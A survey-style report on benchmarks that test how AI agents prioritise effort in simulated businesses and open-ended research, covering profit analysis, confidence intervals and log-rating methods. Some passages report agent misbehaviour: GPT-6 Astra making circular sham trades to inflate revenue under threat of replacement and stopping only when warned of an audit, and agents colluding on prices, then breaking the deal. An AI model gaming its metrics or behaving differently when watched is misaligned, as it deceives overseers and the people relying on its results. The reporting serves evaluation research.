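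Opus took 40% more actions than Sonnet and had slightly more revenue, but its profit was only about a third of Sonnet's. At Sonnet's profit margin, Opus would have made about $10,400 more, which is the entire gap between them. Some of Sonnet's margin came from bargaining. The two farmers together earned $3,100 in Sonnet's runs and $10,400 in Opus's, while the retailers earned $22,800 in Sonnet's and $35,800 in Opus's. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely a transfer from its suppliers. The six firms together made less money in Sonnet's runs than in Opus's.

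This makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of priorities. Bidding far below a farmer's asking price is a choice about where to look for profit, and evidently a good one, but getting the farmer to accept takes negotiating skill, and it helps that farmers have only two roasters to sell to.

The two leaders also needed fewer model calls. Agents work in a terminal and can write scripts that issue several market commands in a row. One of Astra's scripts accepted offers above a minimum price ($44 per kg for specialty coffee, $14.50 for ordinary), paid due invoices, and listed any stock not yet on sale. Each of these steps still took 30 simulated minutes, so the script reduced model calls but not market time. Astra took 2.7 actions per call and Sonnet 1.6, while the other six models took about one or fewer.

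A script of this kind is an investment like the tools in AllocBench, but a much safer one, because the agent knows the roaster will have invoices to pay for 90 days. It also settles a routine decision in advance, which can be a drawback. For example, a minimum price that suits an ordinary week may be too low during the festival unless the agent remembers to raise it. Astra and Sonnet differ from the other models in many ways, so their success doesn't show how much the scripts helped.

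The number of messages an agent sends is also not a reliable sign of good priorities. In the June 2026 version, GPT-5.5 earned the most and sent about 140 messages per run, and Sugiura and colleagues suggested that frequent communication was an important reason for its success. In the current version, Sonnet 5.5 earned the most and sent 37 messages, the fewest of any model at its highest setting. Kimi K3.1 Pro sent 261, more than a quarter of all its actions, and earned $3,559.

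### Idle drift in an older model

The term idle drift comes from the June version of CoffeeBench. On about 40 of the 90 days, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, did nothing except end the day. It lost $630 on average, while a roaster that never acted lost $2,765 and GPT-5.5 made $3,109 in profit.

Long inactivity began on day 26 of one run, day 66 of another and day 25 of the third. In the first of these runs, Haiku wrote an orderly status report on day 26. The business had $13,225 in cash and 78 kg of stock, and freshly roasted coffee had just arrived. Haiku described the business as running at "peak efficiency" and said that it would spend the remaining 64 days carrying out its established strategy. It then ended that day and every remaining day without answering its messages or selling anything.

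The facts in the report were sound and the plan was sensible, but the agent acted on neither. An evaluator who read only the agent's written reasoning could easily have missed this failure. Counting the days on which the agent did nothing but wait would have revealed it at once, because a roaster with stock to sell almost always has something useful to do. The count would have been less useful for GPT-5.6 Terra in the Village, which kept taking actions while it waited.

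Sugiura and colleagues don't know what caused the drift. They suggest that the long record of past events may have changed the model's behaviour, or that the model was trying to save tokens. Haiku's day 26 report listed about 103,000 of its 200,000 tokens as used. The researchers had also switched off or minimised reasoning for every model in the June version, but the others kept working, and only Kimi K2.6 among them had any idle days, about four on average.

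Its successor, Haiku 5.5, took 772 actions and earned $5,040 at its highest reasoning setting. At its lowest, it took 209 actions, about two a day, and lost $543. That may be a milder form of the same problem, or the model may have been doing less of everything. An evaluator would have to see how the actions were spread over the 90 days to tell which.

### A year in an online shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs for longer and offers more products than CoffeeBench, which lasts three months and has four products. Agents run an online shop for a simulated year, choosing from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time. The shop holds no stock. It buys each item from the supplier as soon as a customer orders it but gets paid only after delivery,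 so a sudden rush of orders can use up its cash. Refunds and bad reviews arrive later still.

The agent gets two opportunities a day to act, 730 in all, and may use as many commands as it likes within a time limit. Listing slots and early cash are therefore scarcer than actions. The simulation also penalises neglect. A product's visibility starts at 20% of its maximum and rises to 100% over 14 days. After that, for a listing $a$ days old, it is

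$$g(a) = 0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-0.0092(a-14)}$$

The formula gives 50% at about day 102. If nothing else changes, an agent that fills its shop and then leaves it alone will lose half of its customers in the three months after the peak. To avoid this, the agent has to keep looking for new products, so the simulation matches an open-ended goal better than a job with an end point would.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two scaffolds, three times each, for 48 runs in total. One scaffold, ReAct, is a minimal loop around the shop's commands. The other, Hermes, adds planning tools, a fuller memory and the ability to run code. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with 59,460 yuan on average, or 27.3% of the human participants' 217,610. A rule that removed slow or troubled products each day and replaced them using the daily market report finished with 24,480 yuan. Six of the 16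 combinations of model and scaffold did worse than this rule.

The human comparison rests on three people with no experience of e-commerce, who each ran the shop once, through a visual dashboard, over five calendar days. They acted at every opportunity and issued about 8,300 commands each, compared with about 1,400 for Qwen in Hermes. They made less profit per yuan of sales than 14 of the 16 combinations, but handled 9,442 orders, nearly three times as many as the busiest combination. Because profits also pay for later purchases, an early lead can grow, so a fourfold gap in final assets doesn't mean that people made decisions four times as well.

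The best evidence that the people chose products better is a monthly demand score. A score of 80 means that the average product in the shop was in greater demand that month than 80% of the catalogue. The people's score rose from 56 in June to over 80 in December and January, while the fixed rule's score stayed near 50 and the models' scores improved less or less consistently. However, choosing products in demand wasn't enough on its own to raise profits. Claude Opus 4.8's products suited the season better in later months, but it cut its range from an average of 37 products to 12, and its profits didn't improve.

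### Four ways the shops went wrong

A comment posted with *MerchantBench* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists four ways the agents failed. They gradually stopped acting, narrowed their work to a few routines, failed to respond to delayed news, or built on mistakes in their memory.

Qwen3.7-Max in the minimal scaffold acted at 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Activity fell more abruptly in one Kimi K2.6 run, where the agent decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover. It did nothing at 355 of the 523 remaining opportunities, although it still had workable options. It had no other project to work on, so even a small chance of recovery would have justified some effort.

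The narrowing is easier to miss because the agent still looks busy. As Qwen3.7-Max issued fewer commands, the share that checked for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34%. It kept reacting to price changes and delays but rarely looked for new products or changed prices on its own initiative. The checks protected its product range, which was losing visibility every week.

When news is delayed, an agent has to connect a refund with a decision it made earlier. In the runs that Shi and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the responsible product and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product for further observation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected listings unchanged after refunds. The human participants went further than the models. When a popular product caused trouble, they searched for a similar one with the same keywords so that they could remove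 the problem and keep the customers.

Mistakes in memory can distort every later decision. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and it went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The inference was wrong because each product in this simulation has its own demand, so an empty slot earns nothing. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max recorded day 285 as the end of the year, so it stopped filling empty slots on day 282, with 83 days left. Stopping would have been reasonable if the date had been right, since a new product needs two weeks to reach full visibility. Checking the calendar would have prevented the resulting loss of products.

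These cases show how an agent can go wrong, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many runs each pattern affected or how much money it cost. They say only that the patterns may contribute to the gap between agents and people. Activity alone doesn't explain that gap. The fixed rule acted at every opportunity and still did poorly, while Qwen in Hermes earned the most of any agent despite acting only 22% of the time during one 30-day stretch.

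### Other businesses, other limits

What a test shows about an agent's priorities depends on which resource the agent can run out of. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), that resource is money. The benchmark puts agents in charge of a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent has 34 tools and can take as many actions as it likes each week, but it has to divide its money among advertising, research, product development, customer support, server capacity and market research. The company has 26 groups of potential customers, and the agent never sees how satisfied they are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media.

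Many of the choices trade a quick gain against a later one. General product improvements reach all customers, but competitors copy them quickly, while improvements for one group are harder to copy. Research takes days or weeks, and the damage from a bad decision may appear only when customers leave.

Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only models to finish with more than $1 million, and even they didn't do so consistently over three runs. No model did as well as a fixed rule written by the researchers. The starting balance is also a rough baseline for doing nothing, because a company with no customers has little reason to spend money, though it may have some fixed costs. Most of the models finished below that baseline.

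Chen and colleagues also describe how the models' behaviour changed during a run. Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the simulation. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and built a larger customer base, then became more passive once it had a cushion of cash, and its customer count fell to zero partway through. Because the score is final cash, a model that has stopped running the business can still finish ahead of one that went bankrupt trying. An evaluator should therefore look at the customers as well as the cash. (A different test from the same month, *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), also uses the name CEO-Bench. It presents invented companies and asks the model how to reallocate their resources.)

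*EcoGym* (2026) makes actions much scarcer than CoffeeBench does. It has three simulated economies: a vending business that allows four decisions a day, a freelance job market that allows five, and an online platform that allows one. The vending business has more than 600 products and the job market more than 5,000 tasks, so an agent can deal with only a tiny share of them on any day. A wasted decision clearly takes the place of one that could have been useful. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent protects its time could learn more from this design than from CoffeeBench, where most models left a third or more of their actions unused.

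Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, created Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with customers, late deliveries and suppliers that try to cheat it. The score is the average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. According to an unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, plus $100 for every million tokens it writes. The summary puts a typical run at 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000. If those figures are right, deliberation is one of the largest expenses in the business, and the agent has to judge whether thinking more about a decision is worth the money.

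Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email each other and began to coordinate their prices, but Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The final balance therefore depends partly on whether other agents keep their promises, which makes it a poor measure of how well the winner divided its effort. Even in Anthropic's real shop, which a Claude model ran, some influences of this kind were outside the agent's control.

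### How to read a profit figure

With only three runs, the ranking of two similar models means little. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for a model's true average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the observed average, $s$ the standard deviation, $n$ the number of runs, and $t$ a factor that is 4.30 for three runs. For Sonnet 5.5 in CoffeeBench this gives about $7,100 to $24,700, and for Astra about $12,400 to $16,300. Either model could be the better roaster. For five runs, $t$ is 2.78, which makes the interval half as wide for the same standard deviation. This is a strong reason to pay for two more runs.

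The scaffold adds further uncertainty. Sugiura and colleagues repeated the 90-day test in another scaffold, Terminus-2, and Opus 5.5 earned $12,194 instead of $5,577. The standard deviation in Terminus-2 was $7,715, so the difference may be due to chance. MerchantBench's rankings are uncertain for the same reason. Qwen3.7-Max earned almost three times as much in Hermes as in the minimal scaffold, but its results in Hermes varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average across the two scaffolds.

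The level of competition also affects how much the models earn. When the weaker Qwen3.8-Flash ran the other five firms in 30-day tests of CoffeeBench, Sonnet's income rose from $4,324 to $7,920 and Astra's from $3,046 to $7,437. The ranking of the five models tested stayed the same. It changed when the models played other roles, with Opus the best farmer and Astra the best retailer. Anyone who claims that one model runs a business better than another should therefore specify the business, the scaffold and the competitors.

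To work out why a profit is low, an evaluator can start with the days on which the agent did nothing. If there are many, as with Haiku 4.5, better bargaining or arithmetic would have helped little until the agent started working again. If the agent stayed active, the evaluator can look at its prices and margins next. Comparing the farmers' and retailers' incomes, as Sugiura and colleagues did, shows whether the agent sold too little or gave too much away. Wrong beliefs about dates or demand suggest a memory problem, and the evaluator can find them by checking the agent's notes against the log. These checks can't separate selection loss from execution loss exactly, but they rule out some explanations with little effort.

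A simulation can also remove some of the other skills by design. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run an online shop for a year, fixed rules set every supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words. An agent therefore can't talk a supplier into an unrealistic deal. The benchmark also scores six capabilities separately from profit, and none of the 18 models tested was strong on all six. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, multiplying its starting balance by about 14, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud and earned less per tool call than Claude Fable 5.

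Average profit per command is easy to misread because it doesn't show how much each additional command earned. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes made about 41 yuan of profit per command, while the human participants made about 26. The humans issued more commands, but the extra ones still earned them a great deal, and the test did not reward using fewer. A low average suggests poor priorities only if commands are expensive or limited, or if the later ones earned almost nothing.

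The evaluator also has to check that the score is worth maximising. In 30-day runs of CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues gave Astra control of both roasters and told it that it would be replaced if it missed a revenue target. In all three runs, Astra made circular trades at inflated prices, which raised revenue without getting any more coffee to consumers. Revenue averaged $34,514, but net income averaged only $187. When the researchers added a sentence warning of an outside audit, the sham trades stopped and revenue fell to $17,252. An evaluator who scored the agent on revenue would have concluded that it used its 20 daily actions twice as well when it made sham trades.

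## Judging how research agents choose what to work on

A research agent has to choose a question, decide which experiment to run next and recognise when an approach has failed. These choices are harder to score than a shop's profit, because a well-chosen experiment can give a disappointing result and it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Evaluators therefore either ask experts to judge the finished work or narrow the task enough to check individual choices.

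### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They then asked those researchers to review the agent's paper on their question as they would any submission. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

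The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the App Store run. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing credit. The researchers fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agent did all the engineering. It debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

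In the personality paper, the traits seemed hand-picked and the training texts were small. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting those words. In the detector paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

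The logs show both agents narrowing their search early. The agent on the personality question planned to explore for about 42 hours and test three methods. It tested one, saw some positive results and settled on it after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial data, and did not change direction in the remaining 100 or so hours. The researchers had seen the same haste in trial runs, so they barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours. However, a subordinate agent could lift the ban by rating the exploration as sufficient. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

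Kirgis and colleagues list five causes of failure. Two are failures of prioritisation: not abandoning dead ends, and misjudging time and money. A third, poor judgement of what counts as publishable research, is partly a prioritisation failure because it affects when an agent stops. The other two are forgotten instructions and uncreative responses to criticism, though the researchers disagree about what causes the lack of creativity. Poor priorities therefore explain only part of the rejections.

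The unspent money is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers doubt that more time or money would have changed the results, and an agent that has run out of ideas gains little from another $1,500. The more serious mistake was probably failing to start again while there was still time to test something else.

A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, went wrong in the opposite way. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, began a larger test of one only late in the run, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The share of its budget that an agent spends is therefore a poor measure of how well it used the money.

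Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed the detector project towards its negative claim. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so the comparison doesn't show how a person would have divided six days.

### What another hour is worth

An older approach is to give people and agents the same problem and compare how their scores rise with time. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that 61 human experts attempted. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

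The slope of such a curve shows how much another hour adds to the score. In 2024, extra hours improved the experts' scores more than the agents'. But a curve can flatten because an agent picks poor experiments or because it can't get good ones to work, and RE-Bench doesn't separate the two. Its agents are also two years old, so the point at which people overtook them is now only of historical interest.

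*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a similar comparison with current models and separates choosing experiments from coding them. The tested model only describes experiments and interprets their results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for both the models and the human participants. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard for comparison.

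The main measure is a compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores, and $C(s)$ is the GPU time each side needed to reach it. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, which took the expert 40, $M$ is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compare most models with another model of similar age and convert the result.

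Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The formula can exaggerate the winner's lead, because the side with the lower score always counts as having used all 40 hours. A lower-scoring expert who reached their final score after 20 hours would still count as needing 40.

Agents have become more likely to keep improving their solutions late in a run. After the first 30 hours, Claude Fable 5.1 still improved its solution in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. But the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Using a little of the budget for repeats can prevent an agent from building on an improvement that was only luck.

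In most of these runs the model could see its score on a validation set, feedback that researchers with open-ended goals often don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would pick one worth solving.

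### Which experiment to run

Agents can usually propose far more experiments than they can run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a helper model that predicts which candidate solutions are most promising. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the helper could also run small pilot experiments. With either version of the helper, the agent took about 15 hours to match the score it had reached in 24 hours without help. The nine hours saved roughly measure selection loss, since the unguided agent had been spending that time on worse candidates.

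Kanke (2026) tested in *rTaste* whether agents can make such choices among their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper they proposed five small experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team. They estimated the chance that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, then ranked the five. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

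In 38% of cases, the experiment an agent ranked first was the one the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. Agents tended to write down obvious follow-ups first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Comparing the agents only with chance would therefore have overstated how well they prioritised.

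The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a baseline that always predicted the average success rate. Kanke measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192 and the baseline scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. That extra work may have improved the proposals, but it didn't measurably improve the agent's forecasts.

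The agents knew that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. The judges saw the outcomes before they rated an experiment's value, so they partly rewarded luck. There was also no human comparison.

*SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions made in the middle of a project. Over six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 scientific projects and often corrected their plans. The benchmark contains 248 of these corrections. For each one, a model reads the project record up to that point and chooses between the agent's plan and the researcher's correction, without being told which is which.

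In one case, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model and asked for tasks that suited it. A later check found that the scoring program had failed to extract the answers, so the same fault would have affected a larger model.

GPT-6 Astra chose the correction 59.5% of the time, and 63.5% at its best reasoning setting. Researchers who were new to the projects and had an AI assistant available chose it 73.4% of the time. The other four models scored between 29% and 39% at the standard setting, well below the 50% that guessing would give. All five scored higher without the project record, although for Astra the difference could be due to chance. A likely reason is that the record includes the original agent's mistaken explanations. In the coding case, Claude Opus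 5 accepted a claim in one note that someone had already ruled out a scoring fault.

Astra scored 54.9% on cases about keeping to the research question, which were among its weakest. In these cases, the agent's plan would have tested a different claim or improved a stand-in measure. Astra scored higher, at 72.2%, when the problem was a suspicious result.

These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary research. Every case began with a plan that a person had thought worth correcting, and Sun and colleagues then kept mainly the cases on which models' answers varied. The human lead over Astra is more informative because people and Astra faced the same cases.

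### One budget for each problem, or one for all

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, began testing AI systems on unsolved mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a system must write a proof or disproof that the proof-checking software Lean accepts. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

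This design makes the models easy to compare because each gets the same chance at every problem. But a model can't move money from a hopeless problem to a promising one. Within each problem, it still has to choose between approaches and decide when to drop one.

Testing a model on all 68 problems at up to $300 each costs up to $20,400. An evaluator could instead give the model the full $20,400 and let it decide how to divide the money. Suppose one problem needs $500 and the model can't solve any of the others. With $300 for each problem, it solves nothing. With a shared budget, it solves one if it recognises the promising problem and keeps enough money for it. The difference between its scores under the two designs would measure the effect of letting it choose how to divide the budget. Evaluators may find a difference, since at least some of the problems are solvable. Epoch AI reported in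 late October that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them since the launch.

*$R^3$-Bench* already tests shared budgets on smaller problems. For research, *RSIGym* (2026) gives an agent one budget to divide among generating data, training models and evaluating them, all within a single project. Every call reports its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and the software stops a training run when the money runs out.

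*PrimeScientist* (2026) compares rules for deciding which research plan to develop next and keeps the rest of the system the same. One rule picks at random and another always takes the plan with the highest estimated value. A third, called UCT, picks the plan with the highest

$$\bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the average value of plan $i$ so far, $n_i$ the number of times the system has tried it, $N$ the total number of tries, and $c$ a constant that sets how much the system explores. The second term favours plans that the system has hardly tried. PrimeScientist's own rule changes the amount of exploration as the budget runs down, and this earned more than a fixed amount. That is evidence that allocation affects research results, but the rule belongs to the scaffold, so it doesn't show that a model would divide the budget well by itself.

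Kanke proposes a test that would show this. An agent would receive a fixed research budget, divide it among its own experiments and revise the division after the first results. Human researchers would do the same with an equal budget.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". The definition, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, covers clearly specified tasks done under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities, so an agent could meet this definition without being able to choose a project.

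OpenAI also counts 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't measure the value of the work either, because an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds to the count.

Anthropic's measure comes closer to measuring who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Because the share describes only Claude's role, it would rise just as much if Claude led poor projects as good ones. Both companies reported their own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

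According to gentic.news, another Anthropic test compared models' suggestions for the next step in research sessions with what the human researcher had chosen. The best model's suggestion was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This looks far more favourable to the models than SciΠvot's result, but the two don't conflict, because the choice of moments affects the score. SciΠvot consists of moments when a person had corrected an agent, and a set of moments when people had chosen badly would favour the models. The percentages mean little unless the reader knows how Anthropic picked the sessions and who judged the suggestions.

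Kanke cites an outside assessment of four leading laboratories in early 2026, in which METR found no sign that any of them relied on its agents to decide what to research or how to spend money. The assessment is older than Anthropic's 26% figure, but both could be true, since an agent can lead a project that somebody else chose and paid for.

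## Scoring priorities from the record of an open-ended run

Most open-ended runs have no known best result and no expert who faced the same choices. The evaluator has only a log, an outcome and a bill. That is enough for a rough estimate of how well the agent set its priorities, if the evaluator works through six steps:

1. Before the run, write down what counts as value.
2. Log every action with its cost.
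3. Divide the log into activities.
4. Ask experts who don't know the outcome to rate each activity's expected value, given what the agent knew at the time.
5. Calculate each activity's share of the cost, the value that the agent gave up, and how far the experts agree.
6. Repeat the run.

The result is an estimate of regret in which expert judgement replaces the values that the designer of a test would have set.

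### Advice from open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues classify an evaluation as open-world by its overall pattern across five dimensions. Such an evaluation typically runs in a live setting with real users and services, and its tasks would take a person days or weeks. There are few enough tasks for people to study each one closely. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs. No single dimension is decisive, so Claude's attempt at Pokémon counts even though it took place inside a game.

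They make six recommendations:

- State which ability the evaluation measures and what a successful run would prove.
- Allow human help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people stepped in.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies.
- Do dry runs first.
- Report the cost alongside the result.

The first recommendation addresses disputes like the one over a C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote for about $20,000. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the compiler with professional ones. Both could be right, because the experiment had no stated standard for judging the result.

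This advice is meant to show what an agent can do at its best, so a study of priorities needs to change two parts. If people rescue an agent as soon as it gets stuck, nobody learns whether it would have given up on its own, so an evaluator should decide in advance how long to let it struggle. The evaluator should also avoid telling the agent about the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues did tell the agent in the App Store run, arguing that publishing an app shows that an agent can do it, whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. But priorities are partly habits, and an agent that expects people to read its log may work more diligently than usual.

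The method also has limits that its proponents acknowledge. Nobody can reproduce a run exactly, and the internet changes between runs. Judging the output takes experts' time, and reviewers will miss things in logs that can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. The most serious limit for comparing priorities is that a few runs can't rank agents, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents.

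### Deciding what counts as value

For a charity fundraiser, an evaluator has to decide whether to count only money received by the deadline or also pledges and new subscribers who might give later. An hour spent on a mailing list is useful if the score covers the next year, but a distraction if it covers only money received by the deadline. An evaluator who decides this after the run can make almost any allocation of the agent's time look good or bad. The evaluator should therefore write down the scoring rules before the run, including rough dollar values for other outcomes, such as $2 per subscriber, and deductions for harm, such as complaints about unwanted email.

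The evaluator should also write down what the analysis is for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the purpose determines which errors matter. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can easily dismiss false alarms by hand and should worry about missed cases. Someone estimating how much a habit lowers an agent's results has to worry about both, because either kind biases the estimate.

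### Recording actions and costs

A useful log includes the agent's instructions, the output of its tools, the work of any subagents, every human intervention, and the time, tokens and money that each action used. The instructions are easy to lose because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, they come from the task, the scaffold and the model's provider. Without them, a reviewer may blame an agent for doing what it was told to do. The log should also record who chose each setting, such as the five-minute checking interval in the App Store run.

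An activity's share of a run can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in time, tokens or money. Waiting uses many hours and few tokens, while deliberation can use many tokens in little time. The relevant measure is the resource the agent was short of.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, remove incomplete runs before analysing the rest. That makes sense for runs cut short by a crash, but a run that ended because the agent used up its whole budget should stay in the analysis, since it may be the clearest case of bad allocation in the set.

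Faults in the test can cause some of an agent's apparently wasted effort. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks of τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then asked language models to re-grade the answers and checked each question by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults such as database errors or ambiguous instructions. When they excluded these, the 13 agents' average rate of solving a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An evaluator who finds an agent struggling for hours should first check whether the agent could have overcome the obstacle.

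### Dividing the log into activities

An activity is a stretch of work with one purpose, such as writing to last year's donors. Defining activities too broadly hides wasted time. "Build the website", for example, might include one hour on the payment form and five on fonts. If activities are defined too narrowly, nobody can value them, because a single click is worth nothing on its own.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made set of labels called Act-ONOMY. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, retrieval and executing, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The paper's software splits a log into turns, picks out the phrases that show what the agent is doing, and labels each one.

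To test the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sentences about agents' behaviour from research papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters sort 50 activities into "worthwhile" and "not worthwhile". Each rates 35 as worthwhile, and they agree on 40 of the 50. Then $p_o$ is 0.8, $p_e$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and kappa is only 0.52.

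The two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.87 on the broad actions and 0.72 on the sub-actions. Kappa between a language model and the main human rater was 0.74 on the broad actions and 0.71 on the sub-actions. Twenty sentences is a small sample, and sentences from a published paper are tidier than an agent's log. Gao and colleagues say that the finest labels need more validation before anyone uses them for diagnosis.

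The larger problem for a study of priorities is that these labels describe the kind of act and not its purpose. Writing to a donor and reformatting a scoresheet would both be labelled "executing". A profile showing 30% planning could describe o3's spreadsheets or sensible preparation. Each activity therefore needs a second label for the result it was meant to produce, with evidence from the log. If the log doesn't show the purpose, "unclear" is a better label than a charitable guess.

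### Rating activities without hindsight

For each decision, experts receive the goal, the statement of value, the remaining budget and everything relevant that the agent had seen. The record stops at the moment of choice. Experts write down what they would have done before seeing the agent's choice, so that it doesn't influence their list of options. They then see the choice and estimate how much value it would add on average and how much the best alternative would have added.

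Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the results of any automated analysis, and the researcher's expectations, from human raters. Researchers who rate logs themselves should see the cases in random order. Later records in a long run also reveal earlier outcomes. If the agent is still repairing the payment page in record 40, the repair in record 39 evidently failed. Giving each expert only a few widely spaced decisions from any one run reduces this problem.

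Hindsight is especially unfair to exploration. In an invented example, an agent has ten hours left and can raise $20 an hour by writing letters. It could also try telephoning, which has a 30% chance of raising $60 an hour and otherwise raises nothing. One hour is enough to find out. If the agent tries it and continues only if it works, it can expect

$$0.3 \times (10 \times 60) + 0.7 \times (9 \times 20) = \$306$$

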